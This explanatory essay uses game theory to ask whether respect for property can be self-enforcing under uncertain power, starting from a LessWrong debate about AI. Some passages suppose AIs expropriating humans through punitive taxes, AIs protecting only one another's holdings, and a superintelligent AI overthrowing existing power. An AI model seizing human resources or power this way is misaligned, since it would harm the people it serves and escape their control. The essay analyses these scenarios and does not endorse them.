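# Can strong property rights be an equilibrium when power shifts are uncertain?

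## What does the claim say, and what does one need to know to judge it?

A property right is a recognised claim to use a thing, to keep others from using it and to pass it on. In most countries courts and police enforce such claims, so the owner of a bicycle doesn't have to be stronger than the thief. Governments have no such enforcer for disputes with one another, and neither do rival factions in a country whose courts have stopped working. Economists and political scientists ask whether respect for property can be self-enforcing in such cases, meaning that each player respects it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The same question has lately come up about artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to do most of the economy's work and hold most of its power, would they respect the property of humans and other AIs?

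### The exchange on LessWrong

One argument that AIs would expropriate humans comes from a 2026 comment thread on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. A commenter called Roko had argued that people who no longer produce anything could live off savings in an index fund, which would rise as the economy grew: "You don't have to generate any value to benefit from growth." Another commenter doubted that this could last in a world where 8 billion humans have nothing to contribute and 8 trillion AIs do all the work. The AIs could vote for taxes on land, or even on atoms, so high that humans could no longer afford to exist. The commenter also considered why the young don't expropriate pensioners. The young hope to retire one day, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against the old. Of these reasons, only the difficulty of organising might hold back AIs,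 and the commenter didn't expect it to hold back very clever ones for long.

Roko replied that "others could play the same trick on them", meaning that a group of AIs that votes to take a minority's holdings sets a precedent and may be the minority next time. Roko added that a group won't necessarily do something just because it could gain by it. More generally, Roko claimed that hard property rights "are an equilibrium in a multi-player game" if shifts of power are uncertain and either the players are risk averse or there are gains from "investment, trade and specialization".

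The claim requires uncertainty about power, plus either risk aversion or gains from trade and the like, but it gives no quantities. The other commenter noticed this, called the claim a possible crux (a point on which the whole disagreement depends), and asked how risk averse the players must be and how large the gains. The same commenter granted that AIs might be "Kelly-ish" about risk, after a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, and that they might gain from investment. Gains from trade and specialisation seemed less certain, since nobody knows how specialised individual AIs will be. Roko answered that property rights have historically tended to be stronger in larger and more technologically advanced societies. Even if that correlation is sound, it doesn't show how much risk aversion or gain is needed, and it may arise partly because wealth makes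 property more secure, rather than the reverse.

Others argue along similar lines to Roko. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes that societies include AIs in existing systems of property law, and expects that AIs who hold property under that law will have reason not to undermine it. Assadi argues that an AI considering expropriating humans will fear being next, and will recall Martin Niemöller's poem about people who kept silent while the Nazis came for others first. Filan (2026), in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, questioned Assadi about this fear and about cases that challenge the argument, including that of the British settlers and the Tasmanians. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, emphasize trade. They argue that basic private law rights for AIs would let humans and AIs make a long series of small, mutually beneficial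 exchanges, which would make peace the better strategy for both. They add that even with such rights, catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

### Equilibria and the threats behind them

An equilibrium, in Nash's sense, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only his own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because nobody gains by switching to the right alone, and driving on the right is an equilibrium in France for the same reason. Since a game can have more than one equilibrium, showing that an outcome is an equilibrium doesn't show that the players will end up in it. Assadi calls the security of property "a focal point in a coordination game". A coordination game is one with several equilibria in which each player wants to match what the others do. A focal point is the equilibrium that stands out to everyone,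 such as meeting at the station clock for two friends who have lost each other in the crowd.

If two strangers meet only once and one can rob the other without consequence, there is no equilibrium in which a purely selfish robber holds back. Restraint can be an equilibrium in a repeated game, where the same players face the same situation again and again with no known last round, because each player can respond to what the other did before. The small exchanges that Salib and Goldstein have in mind are a repeated game in which whoever turns to violence loses the current trade and all later ones.

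The discount factor, δ, determines how much later rounds count. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, a payment of 100 next year counts as 90 now, and the same payment in two years counts as 81. δ also includes the player's chance of surviving to the next period. A player who would weigh next year at 0.99 if sure to survive, but who has a one in ten chance of not surviving, has a δ of about 0.89. An income of 10 in every period, starting today and continuing for ever, is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is 100 when δ is 0.9.

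The simplest way to deter seizure is a trigger strategy, in which players respect everyone's holdings until someone seizes, and never again after that. Suppose that two players have 10 each per period, and that one of them can take all 20 today. If he does, nobody respects holdings afterwards, and each later period is worth 8 to him. Whether he seizes depends on his patience, measured by the discount factor δ. If δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 100 and seizure is worth 20 + 72 = 92, so he holds back. If δ is 0.8, restraint is worth 50 and seizure is worth 20 + 32 = 52, so he takes everything.

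The threat of collapse deters seizures only if players believe it would be carried out. A shopkeeper who vows to burn down his own shop if anyone steals from it will deter few thieves, since he would have no wish to do it after the theft. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be a best reply to the others' plans from every point the game could reach, including points after someone has broken the rules. The threat of collapse meets this requirement because once everyone expects everyone else to grab whenever they can, a player gains nothing by refraining, so grabbing is his best reply. But after a seizure, all the players might do better to forgive and start afresh than to live on in the collapse, and if a would-be seizer foresees forgiveness, the threat will deter him much less.

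### Where uncertainty, risk aversion and gains come in

The LessWrong dispute is entirely about the figure of 8 in the example above. Suppose that in the collapse whoever is strong takes all 20, and a coin toss in each period decides who is strong. Each player then averages 10, the same as when both were safe. If a player cares only about averages, he loses nothing in the long run by causing the collapse and gains 10 on the day he does it, so uncertainty about power can't restrain him by itself. The collapse has to be worth less to him than an average share of today's output, and the second half of Roko's claim contains two possible reasons why it would be. A player who dislikes risk will prefer a steady 10 to a coin toss between 20 and nothing. And if people who feel secure plant orchards and trade with their neighbours, a secure player has more than 10 and loses the difference in a collapse.

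The coin toss also matters. A player who was sure to stay strong would get 20 in every period of the collapse, so he would face no risk, however much he disliked it.

In this literature, a player is risk averse in resources if, of two lotteries with the same average payout, he prefers the one with less spread. This is usually because each further unit of resources is worth less to him than the one before, and it doesn't mean he is timid or reasoning badly. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, argues for training AIs to be risk averse. Its example is an AI that would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble averages $50, so the AI gives up $10 on average for certainty.

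Economists often measure the trait with one number, γ, in the utility function

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is what the player has to consume and u(c) is how much that is worth to him. At γ = 0 the function is just u(c) = c, and the player is risk neutral: twice as much is twice as good. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of c takes its place. A player with logarithmic utility gains as much from going from 10 to 20 as from going from 1,000 to 2,000, and he bets in just the way the Kelly rule prescribes. With higher γ the value of extra resources falls off faster still.

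Applied to the $40, this means that a player who starts with nothing prefers the sure sum once γ is above about 0.24. At γ = 0.5 he would swap the gamble for anything over $25. At γ = 1, where his utility is logarithmic, he would take any sure sum, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But a logarithmic player who starts with $1,000 takes the gamble, because he keeps his $1,000 at worst, and at that level of wealth the spread between $1,000 and $1,100 matters little to him. So the answer to the question to Roko about how risk averse the players must be depends on both γ and how much a player would have left after a bad period.

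### What counts as a strong property right

Almost any peace can look like respect for property from outside, so "strong" needs a definite meaning. Property rights are strong when nobody seizes another player's holdings, even when a seizure would succeed. Seizure means taking holdings without the owner's consent, whether by force or by rewriting the rules.

Gold in a good vault doesn't meet this standard, because thieves leave it alone only while they expect to fail. If the guard falls asleep one night, they take it. A peasant's harvest doesn't meet the standard either if his lord takes a third of it every year. The lord stops at a third because a starving village would yield nothing next year, so the peasant can count on the rest well enough to sow again. But the lord can raise his share whenever it suits him. A player might be content to live under either condition for a long time, even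 though no one has shown the restraint that Roko's claim is about.

Taxes blur the line somewhat. Roko allowed for a land tax as long as it rose more slowly than people's investments, and few would call a tax theft if owners of every sort accepted it to pay for courts and roads. But in the objection, the strong would choose taxes to make the weak run out of money. That is seizure by changing the rules, even if a vote is held first. Reasonable people will disagree about many taxes that fall between these two kinds.

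Some writers deny that property could ever be strong in this sense. *on owning galaxies*, an essay on whether anyone's holdings would outlast the arrival of superintelligent AI, describes property rights as "always held up by a level of violence and power", and as entries in government databases that an AI need not respect. Assadi holds that the security of property does not depend on the balance of hard power. These positions are closer than they sound. Fear does restrain the players in the trigger strategy, but they fear what would happen to everyone's holdings after a seizure, and the holding they leave alone may be unguarded. The essay's real disagreement with Roko is about the facts. It describes an AI so much smarter than everyone else that it overthrows the present system of power. If such an AI could also count on staying in power, future power shifts would no longer be uncertain,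 and Roko's claim would not apply to it.

### Existence, arrival and coverage

If respect for property is a subgame-perfect equilibrium among patient players whose power may rise or fall, that settles Roko's claim as worded, which is only that "an" equilibrium of this kind exists. Whether anyone should take comfort from it depends on two further questions.

One question is whether the players would reach the equilibrium in which property rights hold. Collapse is also an equilibrium, which is why the threat of it is believable. Players who start there, or who expect one another to grab, have no selfish reason to stop grabbing alone. The arrangement in which the lord regularly takes a third may be another equilibrium. An explicit bargain might help the players reach the better outcome. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which major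 powers such as the United States and China agree to share at least some future resources before either knows which of them would otherwise dominate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) The timing follows Roko's logic, since a power that might lose has a reason to insure itself. But the bargain relies partly on third parties to enforce it and on AI tools that the powers use to bind themselves. These address a commitment problem, which is that a player can't bind his later, stronger self to a bargain made now. A fully self-enforcing equilibrium wouldn't need them.

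The other question is whose property the equilibrium covers. A trigger strategy has to specify which violations set off punishment, and the mathematics doesn't require that these include thefts from every owner. Slaveholders in the American South respected one another's land and money while treating other human beings as property. AIs could likewise punish every theft from an AI and ignore every theft from a human, and this too might be an equilibrium among players who fear for their own holdings. Roko's reply about the "same trick" works only if the AIs would see the expropriation of humans as a threat to themselves.

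## When does a player who could seize everything choose not to?

In the trigger-strategy example, each period of the collapse was worth 8 to the seizer, and his decision depended entirely on that figure. The figure should follow from things people can argue about, such as how long power lasts, how much the players dislike risk, and how much more they produce when they feel safe. The model below connects these, and is an illustration built for this text, not taken from a published paper.

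### The common model

Two players each produce 1 unit per period, or 1 + g if their holdings are safe. In each period one player is strong, and he stays strong in the next with probability q. If q is 1/2, each player is equally likely to be strong next period, and if q is 1, the strong player keeps his power permanently. The strong player can take everything the other has except a floor, s, such as a skill or coins buried in the woods. After any seizure, cooperation collapses. From then on, each player produces only 1 per period, and whoever is strong takes all but the floor. Since a small theft causes the same collapse as a large one, a player who steals at all may as well take everything he can.

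If the strong player holds back today and both players continue to hold back, he gets 1 + g in every period. If he seizes, he gets 2 + 2g − s today, which is their total output minus the floor. After that, he gets 2 − s whenever he is strong and s whenever he is weak.

To compare a steady income with one that jumps about, it helps to turn both into averages per period, by multiplying their present values by 1 − δ. In such an average, today has a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods together have a weight of δ. With δ at 0.9, that is a tenth for today and nine tenths for the future. So the strong player respects the other's holdings if

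u(1+g) ≥ (1−δ)·u(2+2g−s) + δ·[π·u(2−s) + (1−π)·u(s)].

The left side is his payoff in a safe period. On the right, the first term covers the period in which he seizes everything, and the bracket is his average payoff per period during the collapse. π is the share of future periods in which he is strong, with nearer periods weighted more heavily, so it depends on δ as well as q.

One can find π by looking a single period ahead. With probability q the player is still strong next period, and his share of everything after that is π again. With probability 1 − q he is weak, and since the players are alike, his share from then on is what the other's would have been, 1 − π. So

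π = q·[(1−δ) + δπ] + (1−q)·δ(1−π),

and solving for π gives

π = 1 − (1−q)/(1−δ(2q−1)).

π is 1/2 when a coin toss decides who holds power each period, and 1 when power is permanent. If q and δ are both 0.9, π is about 0.64. Power then lasts ten periods on average, but the player still expects to be weak for more than a third of the future, after discounting.

The players differ only in who is currently strong, so if one would choose not to seize everything when he is strong, the other would choose the same when he is. Respecting property rights is then an equilibrium.

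### Why uncertainty isn't enough

Suppose that the players are risk neutral and that security adds nothing to output, so γ and g are both 0. Only uncertainty about power could now hold the strong player back. Respect gives him 1 per period. The right side of the condition simplifies to

1 + (1−s)·(1−δ)/(1−δ(2q−1)),

and the second term is positive for every δ below 1, whatever q is. (If s were 1 there would be nothing to take.) So the strong player always seizes. With no floor and a δ of 0.9, seizure is worth an average of 1.10 per period if power is a coin toss, and about 1.36 if q is 0.9. Even if power were certain to change hands every period, so that he would lose tomorrow what he took today, seizure would be worth 1.05.

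The strong player gains by seizing because the two players always produce 2 units in total, and seizure only redistributes them. He gets an extra unit now and loses one later, if at all, and he values a unit today more than a unit later. Greater patience makes this gain smaller but never eliminates it.

So the "either ... or" in Roko's claim is essential. In this model, uncertain power protects nothing without risk aversion or gains from security.

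### Seizure that ruins what it takes

Roko's claim leaves out a third reason for restraint, which is that seizing things tends to damage them. For example, soldiers trample the wheat, and the engineers who knew how to run the factory flee.

Suppose that every seizure destroys half of the loot, and that γ, g and s are all 0 and power is a coin toss. On the day of the seizure the strong player has 1.5, which is his own unit and half of the other's. In the collapse he has 1.5 or nothing, for an average of 0.75. He holds back if

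1 ≥ (1−δ)·1.5 + δ·0.75,

which is true once δ reaches two thirds, or about 0.67. If a seizure destroys only a tenth of the loot, δ has to be about 0.95, and if it destroys nine tenths, 0.18 will do.

However, the damage has to recur. If only the first seizure were wasteful, the average payoff after a collapse would be 1 per period, the same as under respect for property rights, and the strong player would still gain half a unit in the first period. A single destructive coup deters a risk-neutral player only if he loses more from it than he can take.

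Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that conflict costs economies far more than the usual estimates of what taxes and trade barriers cost by discouraging work and exchange. They count lobbying and lawsuits as conflict, as well as war. They add that enforcing property rights is expensive even in rich countries where property is fairly safe.

But destruction also gives the players a reason not to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that if war would destroy part of the output, both sides do better to divide it peacefully, roughly as they would expect a war to divide it. A collapse that consisted of such settlements might destroy nothing, leaving only the cost of the weapons each side needs to back up its demands.

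### Guns, butter and walls

The standard model of arming has no future in it. Two equally productive players each divide a resource between guns and butter, and then contest all the butter. Player 1 wins it with probability

G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two stocks of guns, and m, between 0 and 1, measures how decisive guns are. The players can't both be unarmed in equilibrium, since the smallest gun wins everything against an opponent who has none. In the only equilibrium, each puts a share m/(m + 1) of his resource into guns. At m = 1 that is half, so the players make half the butter they could have made.

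This gives another way to calculate what the players lose in a collapse. Suppose that after a seizure the common model turns into this arms race in every period, with m = 1, and each player averages 0.5. A risk-neutral player who catches the other unarmed gets 2 today. He holds back if 1 ≥ (1−δ)·2 + δ·0.5, which again requires a δ of at least two thirds.

Settlements change this calculation less than one might hope. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that players who divide the butter according to their chances in a war arm just as heavily as players who mean to fight. Arming falls if they instead share equally what they save by avoiding the war. If war would destroy half the butter, each then puts a third of his resource into guns rather than half. But each player now averages 0.67 per period after a collapse, which makes the collapse less of a deterrent, so a strong player holds back only if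 δ is at least 0.75.

Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) points to a similar tension. He found that anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Sharply diminishing returns correspond to a low m in the formula above. At m = 0.25, the players spend only a fifth of their resources on guns. This makes anarchy easier to live with but a weaker threat, so δ now has to reach 0.83.

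So far the players have been equals. If one is four times as productive as the other and m is 1, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas imply that the less productive player arms twice as heavily, because he gives up less butter for each gun. He wins two thirds of the time and expects about 1.67 units per period, compared with 1 in peace. However patient he is, he won't respect the other's holdings unless the other pays him to. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise found that agents whose resources are worth more in production tend to have less power. He also found that players who meet only once may cooperate, and that one may dominate the other even then.

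Defences can protect property even if the players never meet again. In Grossman's *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, two players each have a claim to some resources and divide their effort between producing, defending their own claim and challenging the other's. They end up putting equal effort into attack and defence, and how much each keeps depends on how effective attack is. If an hour of attack is half as effective as an hour of defence, each player keeps two thirds of his claim. Grossman then asks how claims could become fully secure, as borders and personal possessions mostly are. Claims would be fully secure if attacking had a high fixed cost, if laws or norms were strong enough, or if the same players dealt with each other repeatedly. He doubts that these explanations cover every case, because some claims are secure where that cost is low, no such laws or norms exist, or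 the players never meet again. His remaining explanation is that players set up their defences before anyone has decided to attack.

In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) model offensive weapons and fortifications as separate stocks. In one possible equilibrium, nobody makes weapons and all claims are fully secure, but this security depends on everyone putting resources into fortifications.

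Players might try to protect their property jointly. In the one-shot game in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009), each player contributes nothing, because common protection guards his own harvest but also makes it harder for him to steal from others. A king who taxes the players can end the conflict, though he may use the same power to take the surplus. The players can protect their property without a king if they can commit resources to protection before deciding how much to fight, and if production is valuable enough relative to their number, though even then it may not be perfectly secure.

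### A jungle with a fixed order

In an arms race both sides have some chance of winning, but in the "jungle" of Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has at no cost. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the order never changes. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants and is able to take something a weaker agent holds.

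If the goods are houses and each agent can use only one, the strongest lives in his favourite, the next strongest lives in his favourite of the rest, and so on, and nobody evicts anyone. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Under some smoothness assumptions it is also unique and efficient, meaning that no one could be better off without someone else being worse off. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that slightly looser assumptions allow other equilibria.

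In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, the weak keep their houses only because the strong have no use for a second one, though a visitor might mistake this for respect for property. They accept that without limits on consumption the strongest agent would get everything. The standard model assumes that utility always rises with consumption, so a strong player always has a use for more. Piccione and Rubinstein also found production hard to add to their model, partly because a jungle has no owners to run firms. With production, a strong agent may have his goods made in a way that leaves the weak with less than they could have had.

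In a comment at the end of the paper, Rubinstein observes that if everyone knows who is stronger, the strong can get the weak to give up their goods without resistance. This is a problem for the argument that strong players hold back because seizure is wasteful. If nobody resists or arms, seizure wastes nothing, and a risk-neutral strong player loses his reason to hold back. So uncertainty about who would win a fight today, as distinct from uncertainty about who will be strong later, may help protect property by keeping conflict wasteful.

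A war can also create a fixed order where there was none. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two rivals who, in each of two periods, arm and then either settle or fight. War destroys part of the contested resource in both periods, but the winner is rid of his rival and needn't arm again. If guns are as decisive as the model allows and the second period counts as much as the first, both rivals prefer war as long as it destroys less than 20 percent of the resource. If the second period counts half as much, the limit falls to about 14 percent. Patience supports restraint in the common model when power is a coin toss and seizure is wasteful, but here it makes war more attractive because the benefits of victory last. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) add trade to a similar choice. In their model, war ends the need to arm but rules out trade. Two states at peace can trade, but they must renegotiate in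 every period under the threat of war.

### Collapse is an equilibrium too

In the collapse, a strong player who spares the other's unit gets 1 today instead of 2 − s and does not change what happens tomorrow. Collapse is therefore an equilibrium of the common model for any values of δ, q, γ and g, as long as there is something to take, whereas respect requires the condition above.

Whenever the threat of collapse could deter a seizure, both players would want to call the collapse off once it had begun. The threat can work only if the condition for respect holds, meaning that a strong player would rather have a safe income forever than seize from a trusting neighbour. Seizing from a neighbour during a collapse brings in no more than seizing from a trusting one, and usually less, so he would also rather have the safe income than continue the collapse. The weak player has even more to gain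 from peace.

If the players can call off the collapse at once, the threat of it won't deter seizure. But a collapse of limited length may be enough. In the example where seizure destroys half of the loot, the seizer gains 0.5 immediately and then loses an average of 0.25 in each period of the collapse. Three periods of collapse outweigh the gain when δ is 0.9, and six when δ is 0.7. The players could then go back to respecting each other's holdings, if both expect the collapse to end at the same time. A strong player who stops seizing a period too early gives up that period's loot and gets nothing in return.

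## How uncertain must shifts of power be?

In the common model, a strong player who respects property gives up the loot he could take today, and in return he keeps his own holdings in the periods when the other player is strong. This is in effect insurance, and its value to him depends on q, the chance that the same player stays strong from one period to the next.

### Persistence and patience

The formula for π is easier to read in terms of two lengths of time. Let T = 1/(1−q) be the average length of a spell of power, and H = 1/(1−δ) the player's horizon, which is ten periods when δ is 0.9. The share of the discounted future that today's strong player expects to spend weak is then

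1 − π = 1/(T/H + 2δ).

If δ is 0.9, a player whose power lasts ten times as long as his horizon expects to be weak for about a twelfth of the future.

The table applies this to a player with logarithmic utility, a floor of 0.2, gains from security of 0.2 and a δ of 0.9. Respect for property rights gives him 1.2 every period. The last column shows the steady income he would value as much as seizing everything today and living with the collapse.

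| q | Average spell of power | Share of the future spent weak | Steady income as good as seizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 period | 53% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 50% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 10 periods | 36% | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 20 periods | 26% | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 periods | 8% | 1.55 |
| 1 | for ever | 0% | 1.84 |

He holds back from seizing until q reaches about 0.965, when a spell of power lasts 28 periods on average. If δ is 0.99, he holds back until q is about 0.997 and the average spell lasts more than 300 periods. In both cases, he prefers to seize only once the average spell exceeds roughly three times his horizon. So the chance that power shifts in a given period can be far below one half without leading him to seize, at least if he is this averse to risk.

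In the top row (q = 0), power is certain to change hands every period, yet seizure is worth less than at any other value of q. The strong player holds back because he expects to become weak, whether or not he knows when. In Roko's claim, "turnover" would therefore be a better word than "uncertainty".

At the bottom of the table, power is permanent and the insurance is worthless. The player in power compares two certain incomes, 1 + g if he respects property and 2 − s if he doesn't, so risk aversion doesn't affect which is larger. He holds back only if 1 + g exceeds 2 − s, which with a floor of 0.2 means the gains from security must be above 0.8. He also has to be patient, because he can take one rich harvest before the collapse. If g is 1, a risk-neutral player needs a δ of 0.90, and a logarithmic player needs 0.86 because risk aversion makes that harvest a little less tempting.

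### A ruling group that divides everyone's output

In *Power fluctuations and political economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) proved a similar result for an economy in which people choose how hard to work. Several groups supply labour in each period, and total output is the sum of their labour. The group in power then divides the output as it pleases, and it may keep everything. Nobody can make a binding promise about later divisions. Who rules next depends on chance and on who rules now.

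Acemoglu and colleagues ask when such an economy can sustain a "first-best" allocation. In a first-best allocation each group works as much as it would if no one could expropriate it, and each consumes the same amount in every period, whoever rules. What deters the ruling group from taking everything is a strike. After an expropriation, the groups out of power stop working, since the ruler would take whatever they made, and the ruler has to live on its own labour. With δ for the discount factor, a ruling group keeps to the allocation if

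u(c, l)/(1−δ) ≥ v(L) + δV.

This is the sustainability constraint. The left side is the value of consuming c and working l for ever. On the right side, v(L) is what the ruling group gets by consuming, once, its own product and the product of everyone else's labour, L. V is the value of all later periods under the strike. With two groups, V equals π·u₀/(1−δ), where u₀ is the utility of living on one's own work and π is the same share of the future as in the common model.

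Persistence appears only in V. When power lasts longer, a group that takes everything can expect to rule for more of the strike, so V rises while the left side stays the same. Less persistent power therefore enlarges the set of first-best allocations that the groups can sustain. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and colleagues make utility proportional to (c − l²/2)^0.4. Their formulas imply that two groups who share output equally need a δ of about 0.52 if each is equally likely to rule in any period, 0.55 if q is 0.6, 0.71 if q is 0.9 and 0.88 if q is 0.99.

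The result depends on assumptions about utility and patience. Utility is strictly concave, so every group is averse to risk and dislikes swings in its consumption and work. Utility is also finite at zero consumption, which rules out logarithmic utility. All groups share one discount factor, and if it is above some threshold, at least one first-best allocation is sustainable. When none is, consumption and work fluctuate forever as power changes hands. The best sustainable allocation then discourages those out of power from working, much as a tax would, because lower output leaves the ruler less to take.

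Besides risk aversion, the prospect of losing output restrains the ruler. The weak stop working during the collapse, whereas in the common model they go on producing, so here even a ruler who doesn't mind risk is worse off in a collapse. If we drop risk aversion from the numerical example but keep the cost of work, a δ of 0.8 is enough when a coin toss decides who holds power.

A first-best allocation also needn't have strong property rights. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that it may include a permanent transfer from one group to another. Such an allocation wastes nothing and keeps each group's consumption steady, but one group always pays tribute to the other. Their theorem is about waste, so it applies to property rights only when each group keeps what it produces.

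### Why a secure ruler was supposed to be better

The theorem contradicts a well-known idea of the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire. They concluded that a long-lived dictator would govern better than a "roving bandit", who robs a village and moves on, because the dictator has a stake in next year's harvest. On this view turnover is bad, since a ruler who may soon lose power gives little weight to the future.

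Acemoglu and colleagues reply that this presumes a ruler can be rewarded only while in power. In their model, a group that loses power keeps working and consuming, so it can benefit from its earlier restraint. Whether turnover protects property therefore depends on what happens to the losers. The theorem applies if former rulers can retire to their estates. But if their successors kill them, the effective δ falls along with q, because a ruler who is likely to lose power is also likely to die. The same would be true of an AI system that its developers switch off when its successor arrives, unless it cares about what happens afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues also note, in the 2009 working paper of the same name, that distortions still shrink while one group happens to stay in power, so Olson and McGuire are right on that point within the model.

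Even where turnover helps, the players may not want more of it. Acemoglu and colleagues compared q at 0.6 with q at 0.9 in their example. Before anyone knew who would rule first, both groups preferred the lower value. Once one group was in power, its preference depended on its share under the existing arrangement. A ruling group with a small share preferred the higher value, because more persistent power gave it a better threat and so a larger share. A ruling group that already had a large share preferred the lower value, because it didn't need the threat and would have to concede more to a well-entrenched successor. They conclude that societies shouldn't be expected to drift towards institutions that make power change hands more often.

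### Parties of unequal and changing strength

So far a player has been either strong or weak, but Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, allow degrees of strength. In every period, two parties share a pie of fixed size. The party in power has the final say over the division, and each party's strength changes at random. The parties have no contract, so any compromise depends on each knowing that the other will at some point hold power.

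The parties do compromise, but the terms change. The published version, *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (2000), finds that the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last took office. A party that won a larger share at its peak can thus keep some of the benefit after it weakens. This is more orderly than a free-for-all, but it doesn't amount to strong property rights, because a party that reaches a new peak of strength can get better terms. The paper also finds that supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can lead to less compromise.

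One party can also be stronger in the long run even if power shifts unpredictably in the short run. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which party A has the same probability of holding office in every period, regardless of who held it before. Each party can overturn the other's policy. A party gets 1 while only its own policy is in force, 0 while only the other's is, and a middle value while both are. Patient parties leave each other's policies alone only if the middle value is larger than each party's expected share of the time in office. If A governs 30 percent of the time and the middle value is 0.8, both parties cooperate. If the middle value is 0.6, B does better by overturning A's policy whenever it can, since that gives it an average of 0.7.

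The same is true of property. The player in the table, however patient, would seize it if he expected to be strong more than about 82 percent of the time, even if power changed hands at random every few periods.

A weak party that happens to be in office can also make its policy hard to undo, for example by setting up an agency whose decisions go through the courts. This has drawbacks, so a party sure of staying in office wouldn't bother. De Figueiredo found some evidence of such behaviour in American states. Fiscal conservatives with poor electoral prospects were more likely than secure ones to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget. Parties that expect to lose power may therefore constrain their successors instead of treating their opponents well.

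### A decline that everyone can foresee

Power has no trend in the common model, so whoever is weak can expect to be strong again, and that expectation makes their threats and promises worth something. If power is about to shift once and for good, the side that loses it has no such expectation.

Suppose that a single coin toss decides which of two players will be strong permanently, and that both are like the player in the table. Before the toss, each would agree to respect the other's holdings, because an agreement that held would give each player a steady 1.2, whereas a toss for everything is worth only as much to each as a steady 0.61. But after the toss, the winner gets 1.84 by breaking the agreement and only 1.2 by keeping it, so he breaks it. Although both players are very averse to risk, neither needs insurance once the uncertainty has resolved. One-off uncertainty therefore gives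 players a reason to sign an agreement, but no reason to keep it afterward. The bargain between major powers that Forethought describes is an agreement of this sort, which is why it relies on outside enforcement.

A shift in power that everyone foresees can also start a war before it happens. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise its declining rival moderate terms, so that the rival doesn't attack while it still can. But the rival knows that the rising state will be able to demand more once it has risen. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", and need not fear a later attack. War can start this way even if neither state is mistaken about the other or inevitably greedy.

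Powell gives an exact condition for this. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. If they fight, the winner gets the whole flow for ever. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and with probability p + Δ next period. War costs the declining state d and the rising state r in every later period. The declining state is then sure to attack if

δΔ > (1−δ)p + d + δr.

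If δ = 0.9, p = 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.05, the right side is 0.125, so a jump of more than about 0.14 in the rising state's chances makes war certain. With a jump of 0.2, the declining state can expect 6.5 from fighting now. The most it can hope for from peace is 5.95, which is the value of receiving everything today and whatever its rival can't take by force afterwards, so no offer the rising state could make today would be enough.

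The speed of the shift matters more than its size. If the same rise of 0.2 is spread over four periods, with 0.05 in each, the left side is only 0.045 and the condition doesn't hold. Patience makes war more likely here, the opposite of its effect in the trigger strategy. As δ approaches 1, a jump larger than the combined cost of war, here 0.10, is enough to make the declining state attack, because it cares more about the long future in which it will be weak.

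Powell proves a general version for two players. He adds what one player can secure by force today to the discounted value of what the other will be able to secure by force tomorrow. If the sum is larger than everything there is to divide, no peaceful division can satisfy both, and every equilibrium is wasteful. In the example, the declining state can secure 6.5 and the rising state 4.05, which add up to 10.55, more than the total of 10. The sum can never exceed the total in an ordinary repeated game, because nobody's prospects shift.

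It is less clear how often real shifts are that fast. Powell suggests that differences in economic growth move military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he adds that plausible numbers are hard to find for such a simple model. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon says only that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, and that other causes also contributed.

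When the condition fails but the states stay at peace, the declining state may still have to give up territory as its rival grows stronger. It hands over peacefully what it would otherwise lose in a war, so its property rights were never strong in the sense defined earlier.

### Uncertainty that the players don't share

In the common model, both players know q. "Uncertain" can also mean that each side knows something the other doesn't, which tends to make property less safe.

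In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances against Russia at fifty-fifty, if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but Fearon explains that it couldn't simply share this. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the war plan as proof would have spoiled the plan. States want to avoid war, but they also want a good bargain, so they have reason to bluff and to discount what others tell them. In July 1914 Germany's secretary of state expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the Russian warnings did little to change German minds.

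Private information affects the common model through π. The player in the table seizes if he expects to be strong for more than about 78 percent of the discounted future. Two players can both expect this, though at most one can be right, if each knows of his own hidden strengths but not the other's. Each would then seize at the first opportunity, even though an impartial observer would judge their prospects to be equal.

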